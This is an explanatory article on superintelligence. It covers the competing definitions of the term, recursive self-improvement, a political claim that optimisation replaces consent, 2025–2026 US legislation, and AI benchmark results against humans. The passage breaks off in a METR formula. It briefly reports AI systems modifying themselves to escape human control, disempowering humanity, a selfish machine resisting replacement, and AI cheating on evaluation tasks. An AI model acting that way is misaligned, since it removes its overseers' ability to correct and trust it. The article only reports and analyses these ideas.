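# Superintelligence: its definition, self-improvement beyond human limits, and the claim that optimisation replaces persuasion as the source of power

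## The three claims and where they come from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far above the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* popularised the word, defines it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of "humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most people use the word to mean artificial intelligence (AI), although the definition would also fit an enhanced biological brain. Companies and legislators have since adopted the word. Ilya Sutskever left the AI company OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, and Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States.

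Writers often attach two further claims to the definition. The first is that such a system could keep improving itself beyond human limits, because AI would help to build better AI, which would then build something better again. The second, a political claim, is that once a superintelligence coordinates a society, power no longer rests on persuading people or obtaining their consent, but on optimisation, meaning computing whatever best meets a stated objective.

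The first claim is a definition, so it can be vague or unhelpful, but no observation can make it false. The claim about self-improvement is a forecast about a technical process. The political claim is partly a forecast about institutions and partly a view of what power is. A person can consistently accept Bostrom's definition and doubt both forecasts, or expect ordinary software to lead to government by calculation without superintelligence.

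### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traced it to Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Whether the explosion would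 follow is disputed, but most later versions of the self-improvement claim descend from his argument.

Good had been working towards the idea for years. His 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already described a good enough machine designing a better one, after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought one could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the cost, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Because a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, Good suggested letting it improve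 itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The same essay contains an early, modest version of the political idea. Good expected the machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, partly to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they would have caused. People would follow these suggestions if they were sensible and came out of "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The machines would therefore be advisers, whose influence depended on people being impressed enough to listen. Good wanted a single machine of this kind, controlled by the United Nations.

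### Bostrom's definitions and Yudkowsky's loop

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as scientific creativity. He left open what the intellect would be made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The 2014 wording drops the list of fields and compares the system with "humans" rather than "the best human brains", which affects when a machine would qualify.

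Neither wording mentions self-improvement. The 1998 paper introduces it several sections after the definition, as a prediction that once AI reaches the human level, AIs will help construct better AIs and development will speed up. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with the later book, also defines the term first. It then describes "the singularity hypothesis", in which a machine makes a smarter version of itself, the smarter version does the same, and each cycle is faster than the last. Bostrom presents this as one type of scenario and writes that the transition would be momentous even if gradual.

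The book also treats the two separately. The definition is on page 22, according to the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, and the argument about self-improvement is in chapter 4, on pages 62 to 77. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the group's summary of that chapter, Bostrom supposes that people do most of the work of improving an AI system until a point he calls the crossover, when the system's own actions become the main source of its further improvement. He places the crossover between human-level AI and strong superintelligence. Self-improvement is therefore one way a machine might become superintelligent, and a machine that got there another way, or that stopped improving once it did, would still meet the definition.

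Good wrote of *all* intellectual activities, so his machine is by definition better than people at designing machines. Bostrom wrote *virtually all*, which permits exceptions, and AI design could in principle be one of them. That exception is unlikely, but ruling it out requires an argument about AI research. Even if a machine is better than people at the design work, each further improvement may be harder than the one before.

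The loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", and its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In essays from 2008, he used the phrase for an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, so that each gain makes it better at finding the next. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retold Good's argument, saying that machines clever enough to make themselves cleverer would then spot further opportunities to do so and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now covers any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, whether or not people take part. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in capability driven by such a process.

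The phrase "self-improvement beyond human limits" doesn't specify what kind of self-improvement is meant or where it would stop. AI might surpass the best people and still reach a limit. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the idea that AI could start improving itself after it reaches a certain threshold, and criticises the use of "self-improving" as "magic words" that explain everything. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, set out to define several types of self-improving software and to analyse the limits that computation places on them.

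Bostrom's definitions do not cover who governs or by what right. The closest the 2014 book comes is chapter 5, on "decisive strategic advantage", the possibility that a single AI project gains enormous power over its rivals during the transition. This leaves open what the winner's power would be based on. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to excel at persuasion. His 1998 definition includes social skills, and in 2009 he predicted that a superintelligence would be "super-effective" at "persuading and manipulating", along with planning, strategy and philosophy. On that view, a superintelligence might gain power over people by persuading them.

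### The joined claim

Bimal Pratap Shah combines all three claims in *Politics in the Era of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 article that the Nepali newspaper *Republica* labelled as opinion. Shah reports no experiments or data of his own; he interprets recent events as moving in a particular direction. The article is useful here because it states the combined claim openly in a few lines, while other writers leave it implied.

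Shah begins by defending elections, which let citizens choose leaders, limit them and replace them without violence. But he argues that younger people meet authority mainly through feeds, recommendation engines and automated services that constantly adjust, which makes a five-year electoral cycle look out of step. He sketches a possible replacement in which citizens would supply a continuous stream of preferences instead of an occasional vote. Specialised software agents would each represent a value, such as economic growth, equity or environmental sustainability, and negotiate policy with one another, while simulations estimated the consequences in advance. The system would not need to suppress protest, because it could model protest and adjust: "Dissent becomes a variable in an optimization function." His main example of coordination without people is Moltbook, a social platform whose participants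 are AI agents.

He warns of dangers including opaque models that in practice exclude the citizens they are supposed to represent, objective functions (the formulas that define what a system maximises) chosen by a narrow elite, and the decay of the habits of self-government. He wants transparency, auditing and a meaningful human override built in from the start.

Shah brings the three claims together in his last paragraph. He defines superintelligence as an intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every domain "and that can improve itself beyond human cognitive limits". He concludes that once a society relies mainly on such systems to coordinate itself, power "no longer resides in persuasion, representation, or even consent", but in optimisation.

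The first half of that paragraph is close to Bostrom, but the clause about self-improvement is an addition, so a reader who accepts what looks like a definition also accepts a forecast. The political conclusion depends on the condition before it, that a society has made a machine its main mechanism of coordination. Such a society has already decided who governs, or has failed to decide, and Bostrom's definition gives no reason to think that any society will hand coordination to a machine. Shah's warning about elites and objective functions also fits badly with his ending, because anyone who chooses what the system maximises holds much of the power.

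### Three meanings of "optimisation"

Part of the appeal of the joined claim comes from the word "optimisation", which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Shah use for different things.

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. In his equation, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. A company that puts another hundred good engineers to work on its AI model increases the optimisation power applied to that model, even if neither the engineers nor the model has any influence over other people.

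Yudkowsky defines optimisation as an agent's ability to steer the world towards the outcomes it prefers. A strong chess program has this ability only on the chessboard, where an observer can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine, and it can prefer any outcome.

Shah is referring to optimisation in administration, where an office maximises an objective. For example, a housing office optimises if it scores every application and allocates flats to make the total score as high as possible. Both the objective and the office's authority to allocate flats come from outside the calculation.

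Showing that something is true of optimisation in one of these senses does not show that it is true in another. A laboratory can spend enormous effort on a system with high recalcitrance and barely improve its ability to steer the world. A system that is very good at steering outcomes in a game or a laboratory has no control over taxes or pensions until people give it that control or fail to stop it from taking it. A housing office can maximise its objective with a spreadsheet without making any AI system more intelligent.

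### What could count as evidence

The definition raises conceptual questions about whether its wording marks a usable threshold, which humans a system should be compared with, and how many domains "virtually all" requires. Once someone has set a threshold, measured performance can show whether a system passes it in a given domain. Superhuman scores in tested domains don't establish that the system would pass in domains that have no tests.

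The self-improvement claim draws on a wider range of evidence. Growth models can show what follows from given assumptions, such as how quickly ideas can become harder to find before the self-improvement loop dies out, but not whether those assumptions hold. Statistical studies can estimate some of these assumptions, such as how much extra progress has come from each extra unit of research effort, but the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Experiments that give AI systems research tasks show what the systems can do under known conditions. AI companies' records show how much of the real work AI has taken over, but the companies decide what to count and publish. This evidence could show that a loop has started and how fast it is running, but any estimate of how far it would go past the human level remains an extrapolation until a system gets there.

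Conceptual argument matters most for the political claim, because the claim depends on whether optimisation could replace consent at all or would still need people to choose the objective and then comply. Experiments can test the assumption that persuasion is declining as a source of power, which would be less plausible if AI systems turned out to be very good at changing minds. Cases in which machines have coordinated people or public business can show who set the objective, who obeyed, and whether anyone could reverse the result. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but establishing a general shift of power would take many cases, in different countries and over years. Surveys provide fairly direct evidence of whether the public would accept being governed this way, but they show only what experts expect, not whether the experts are right.

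## Definitions of superintelligence and where they set the threshold

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to choose which humans the machine must outperform, by how much, in which domains, and whether its cost and speed matter. Bostrom's 2014 definition is loose on the first three and does not mention cost or speed. "Humans" could mean ordinary adults or the best living specialist in each field, "greatly exceeds" has no number, and "virtually all" allows an unstated number of exceptions. Other writers have made these choices differently, so the same machine can be superintelligent under one definition and fall well short under another.

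### How researchers have drawn the line

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels of machine intelligence: AI, AI+ and AI++. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he equated with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He separated the levels because each step up needs its own argument. A reader might accept that machines will surpass humans but doubt that they will do so by such a large margin. The threshold for AI++ is very high, but no scale exists to measure the difference in intelligence between a mouse and the most intelligent human.

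In a scale he wrote for Arbital, an online reference work, Yudkowsky graded performance one domain at a time. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human system does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman system beats everyone most of the time, while a strongly superhuman one is better than everyone by a significant margin. Optimal performance, the highest grade, cannot be improved on. Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. He includes the optimal grade because some tasks limit how well anyone can do. For example, a careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, so a machine can play the game optimally but cannot be strongly superhuman at it.

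*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes a different scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. It compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms them all. The paper rates generality separately, and only a system that is both superhuman and general counts as superintelligent. The chess program Stockfish, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The scale requires no margin, so a machine that narrowly beat the best person at each task would reach the top level. It also assigns levels by performance on *most* cognitive tasks, which is more lenient than Bostrom's "virtually all".

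The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, requires a superintelligence to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The required lead is therefore larger in fields where the best people are far ahead of their colleagues.

The same group included cost and speed in its definition of an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder". A company reaches it when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Surveys of AI researchers have used a looser cost condition, that machines do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. Bostrom's definition has no cost or speed condition, so it would include a machine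 that took a year and a billion dollars to produce each answer, if the answers were good enough.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This sets the threshold above the typical person, but "all humans" could mean each human separately or all of them working together. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and the statement's signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this demand in a draft bill on data centres.

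Outperforming any individual human is a much lower threshold than outperforming any human institution. A machine could be better at physics than every living physicist and still achieve less than a laboratory that employs several thousand of them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the stricter threshold, considering an agent "more capable than any human institution at any task". He studies what happens to oversight when an agent outperforms its overseers, which are usually courts, legislatures and agencies rather than individuals.

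### The term in American politics

Loose wording matters more in a criminal statute, because developers need to know in advance which systems they are forbidden to build. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations. It defines superintelligence as AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, so a machine only as good as people would qualify. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a stricter threshold, requiring the AI to exceed humans "across most domains". Neither definition gives a margin or specifies which humans to compare the AI with. Both also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity,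 even if it is poor at everything else. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Two Senate bills from 2025 show that the vocabulary is still unsettled. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a bill on testing advanced AI, describes the systems of most concern as able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. This description includes self-modification, much as Shah's includes self-improvement. The other bill, S. 2604, defines AGI, according to BillTrack50, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. That is almost the same threshold that Sanders and Casar's summary gives for superintelligence.

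On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. The passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* do not define "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the accord as calling for these measures at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". "Frontier" means the most advanced models of the day, so this threshold changes as the industry's models improve and does not depend on how they compare with people.

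An executive order that Trump signed on the same day gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory meaning of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition would include an ordinary spam filter. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact. After the midterm elections in November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). If that happened under the current definition, investors could not tell from the term "super intelligence" in a company's filings how capable its systems were.

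### One machine, several verdicts

To compare these thresholds, suppose that people and an AI compete in twenty domains and receive Elo ratings, which are used in chess and predict results from the difference between two ratings. In every domain, a typical professional scores 1500, the best human 1900 and the AI 2100. The AI is better than every human, which is enough for Morris and colleagues' top level. To meet the AI Futures Project's threshold, it would have to exceed the best human by twice the 400-point gap between the best human and the typical professional, which means a rating of 1900 + 2 × 400 = 2700.

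Under the Elo formula, a player who leads by *d* rating points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. With a lead of 200, the AI scores about 76% against the best human, which makes it weakly superhuman on Yudkowsky's scale. With a rating of 2700, it would score 99%.

However, whether an AI meets the requirement of twice the gap depends on the units. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If the professional's strength is 1 when measured in odds, the best human's is 10 and the AI's is about 31.6. The human gap is now 9 and the threshold is 10 + 2 × 9 = 28, so the AI passes even though nobody's play has changed. A definition that multiplies a gap is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

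Now suppose the AI's rating falls to 1850 in two of the twenty domains, which puts it below the best human there. Any definition that requires superiority over the best humans in *all* domains now excludes it. Under Bostrom's 2014 wording, the result depends on whether "humans" means typical professionals or the best humans. The AI still leads typical professionals in every domain, by 600 points in eighteen and 350 in the other two. It leads the best humans by a modest margin in 90% of domains, and the definition does not specify whether 90% is "virtually all".

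| Definition | AI at 2100 in all twenty domains | AI at 1850 in two of them |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Only if 200 points counts as "far" | No |
| Chalmers, AI+ | Yes | Yes, if its strengths can offset the two weak domains |
| Chalmers, AI++ | No | No |
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes against typical humans, doubtful against the best | The same, with more doubt about "virtually all" |
| Yudkowsky's scale | No, only weakly superhuman | No |
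| Morris and colleagues | Yes | Yes, since "most tasks" is enough |
| AI Futures Project | No in Elo points, yes in odds | No in Elo points, doubtful in odds |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Depends on "significantly" | Depends on "essentially all" as well |
| Rost | Depends on how institutions score | No |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Yes | Yes |
| Trump's executive order | Yes | Yes |

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

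Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence in the third chapter of his book. A machine could far surpass people by thinking faster, by running as many copies, or by thinking better.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a person's brain on a computer. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He pointed out that nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor completes about two billion cycles a second. One firing and one cycle do different amounts of work, so the ratio does not show how much faster a machine would think. Speed also helps less when the work has to wait for something in the outside world, such as a cell culture growing.

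A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. Bostrom imagined a planet with today's technology and a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Einstein's calibre, that planet would have 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. He regarded companies and scientific communities as collective intelligences but not superintelligences, because they would have to improve enormously to qualify. Since the definition uses the present as its baseline, he also remarked that modern humanity comes close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

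A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrated this by comparing people with elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. Giving chimpanzees more time or more companions would not lead them to invent chemistry. He argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the forms may differ more in their initial abilities than in what they can achieve in the long run.

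A company can copy software, so whether a large group of human-level AIs would count as superintelligence is a practical question. If a company ran 50,000 copies of an AI that was as good as a typical professional and worked ten times as fast, the copies would do 500,000 person-years of work in a year. They would be very good at tasks that divide into independent pieces, such as searching millions of documents for contradictions. If a task needed ten years of thought from one person, with each step depending on the last, one copy would finish it in a year and the others would add little. A task that needed an idea no copy could come up with might never get done.

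The group could therefore be superintelligent in some domains and ordinary in others, and whether it counts as superintelligent overall would again depend on how "virtually all" is read. Bostrom's 1998 reasons for excluding companies apply only partly to AI copies, which could consult one another in moments and give a single answer, but might still do worse than a single brain at many tasks. Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the number of copies may not matter, because a single copy could already "match or exceed" human performance.

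### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chalmers's levels assume that intelligence is a quantity, like mass. Research on people gives this some support. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern as a single general factor. But the pattern describes differences among people, whose brains are built on the same plan. Abilities need not go together in machines, since a pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

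Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define one scale for every possible agent in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in an environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight. The result is a single number, but no procedure can calculate K in general, and the weights depend on the programming language. It defines a scale without providing a way to take an exact reading from it.

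François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of general intelligence in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that every intelligence is specialised for its circumstances, with a human brain suited to a human life just as an octopus's brain is suited to an octopus's body. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small, very regular subset of those problems, so one system could still be better than another at everything people care about. This answers the argument from the theorem but leaves open whether the abilities people care about increase together.

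Chollet's later paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), makes a more damaging point for anyone who relies on test scores. It defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the system's prior knowledge and amount of practice. If the AI in the example needed a thousand human lifetimes of practice to reach 2100, it would be highly skilled but, by Chollet's measure, not very intelligent. Bostrom's definition refers to performance, so the amount of practice makes no difference in the twenty existing domains. It would matter if a twenty-first appeared, because a person who learned quickly might overtake the machine there. To cope with unfamiliar problems, a superintelligence would need Chollet's kind of intelligence as well as high scores.

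Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People gained most of their power from tools and knowledge, without much change to their brains. On this view, an isolated superintelligence whose advice everyone ignored would have little power, while a mediocre program that controlled an electricity grid would have a great deal. Bostrom's definition would cover only the isolated machine. The part of Sanders and Casar's definition about disempowering humanity tests for power, so it could apply to a system that Bostrom's definition would exclude.

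Narayanan and Kapoor would also compare AI with people who have good tools, including AI tools, which raises the threshold. They expect some tasks to leave little room for improvement on human performance. For example, they doubt that AI can forecast political events much better than trained teams of people, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. If they are right, no machine, however intelligent, could exceed the best forecasters by twice the human gap. Yudkowsky's "optimal" grade allows for such cases, but the AI Futures Project would have to treat them as exceptions.

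Defenders of Bostrom's definition can reply that it doesn't need a single scale. Evaluators can compare an AI with chemists at chemistry and with lawyers at contract law without measuring both skills in the same units. Chalmers defended his own argument in a similar way. He wrote that it did not need general intelligence, only a capacity that helps machines build successors with more of that capacity and that correlates with the other abilities people care about.

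The reply is sound but limited. It does not justify the comparison with a mouse, and it makes the result depend heavily on how the domains are listed. An AI that trails the best humans in two domains out of twenty leads in 90% of them. If each of those two is divided into five specialisms and the AI trails in all ten, it leads in only 18 domains out of 28, or 64%, although its abilities have not changed. Counting also treats all exceptions as equal. An AI that trailed the best people only in poetry and perfumery would have the same number of exceptions as one that trailed them only in poetry and AI research, but the second would be much less able to improve itself.

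## AI results measured against the best humans

AI systems have beaten the best human competitors in some contests where a computer or a panel of judges can check the answers. Most published tests instead compare AI with students, volunteers or contract engineers, so a score "above the human baseline" may mean only that a system does better than an ordinary person new to the task.

### Mathematics and programming

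The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school pupils nine hours, over two days, to solve six problems. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six within the same time limits. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Olympiad coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Of the 630 contestants, 67 won gold and five got full marks, so the models did not match the best pupils.

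At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, 139 teams of three students had five hours to solve twelve problems. A solution counted only if it passed every hidden test. OpenAI's models, which ran under the same time limit but outside the official ranking, solved all twelve, while the best student team solved eleven.

The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, finishing about 9.5% ahead of OpenAI's entry in second place. The contest gave a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers ten hours on a single problem with no known best answer, and ranked entries by the quality of their solutions. AI companies have released several stronger models since, so the human wins of 2025 are weak evidence of who would win today.

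Epoch AI, a research institute, built the FrontierMath benchmark from harder, mostly unpublished problems. Professional mathematicians wrote its top level, Tier 4, to resemble real research, but each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a new Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. Some early scores may have been too low, since correct solutions were marked wrong if the answer key had an error.

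The nearest thing to a human baseline for FrontierMath comes from its easier levels. In 2025, Epoch AI gave eight teams, about 40 people in all, four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Specialists with weeks to spend would do better, and each problem's author already knew how to solve it. Astra's score therefore shows that one system can cover more of mathematics than any one person, but not that it is better than the best specialist in each field.

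In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, models repair real faults in open-source software and hidden tests check the repairs. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. It also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests make models look worse than they are and prior exposure makes them look better, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

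Researchers can test AI on open problems without a human baseline, because everyone who has tried those problems has failed, although some have had few serious attempts. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the more than one thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that the model had found proofs that people had already published.

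A better example followed in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing system, solved Erdős problem 728. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had done this more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt. He cautioned that AI was mostly solving the easier Erdős problems, many of which experts had neglected.

Mathematicians have long tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would explain much about how the prime numbers are distributed. In late November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis,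 and a newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. If the proof holds, a mathematician and an AI together did what no mathematician had managed alone, though it would still matter how much each contributed.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to test AI on that ability. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. For comparison, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

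A model plays through a "harness", the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published Astra's results on both in September 2026, at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

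| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter scored 34 points more than Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the like-for-like gain is smaller but still very large.

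OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol's score depended on the set-up. The two settings were the same ones, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's harness.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the human test, because people don't forget their reasoning between moves. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

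On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as calling this "effectively reaching human parity". Parity here means matching the median member of the public who finished the level. The comparison included nobody who played these games competitively, so the result places Astra above typical people, but how it compares with the best players is unknown. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

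### Computer use and forecasting

OSWorld tests whether an AI can operate an ordinary computer, for example by editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. A script then checks the computer to see whether the task is complete. In the original 2024 version, computer science students who did not know the software well completed about 72% of the 369 tasks. An AI that exceeded this figure would have beaten capable beginners, but an experienced accountant or video editor might still do much better with the programs they use every day.

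OpenAI's score for Astra on the newer OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not comparable with scores that count only completed ones. An agent that did four-fifths of every task would finish none of them, but it would score 80% with partial credit and zero without it.

Forecasting offers a better human comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people identified as unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and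 many of the models answered later ones, so this comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up in about November 2026. AI had already beaten most human entrants in open tournaments. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 cup run by the forecasting site Metaculus. However, a single tournament has only a few dozen questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings.

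### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and publishes later results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and the AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

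METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI on every task, currently six times each, and scores the results automatically. Human reviewers check any runs in which the AI may have cheated.

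Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the time, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

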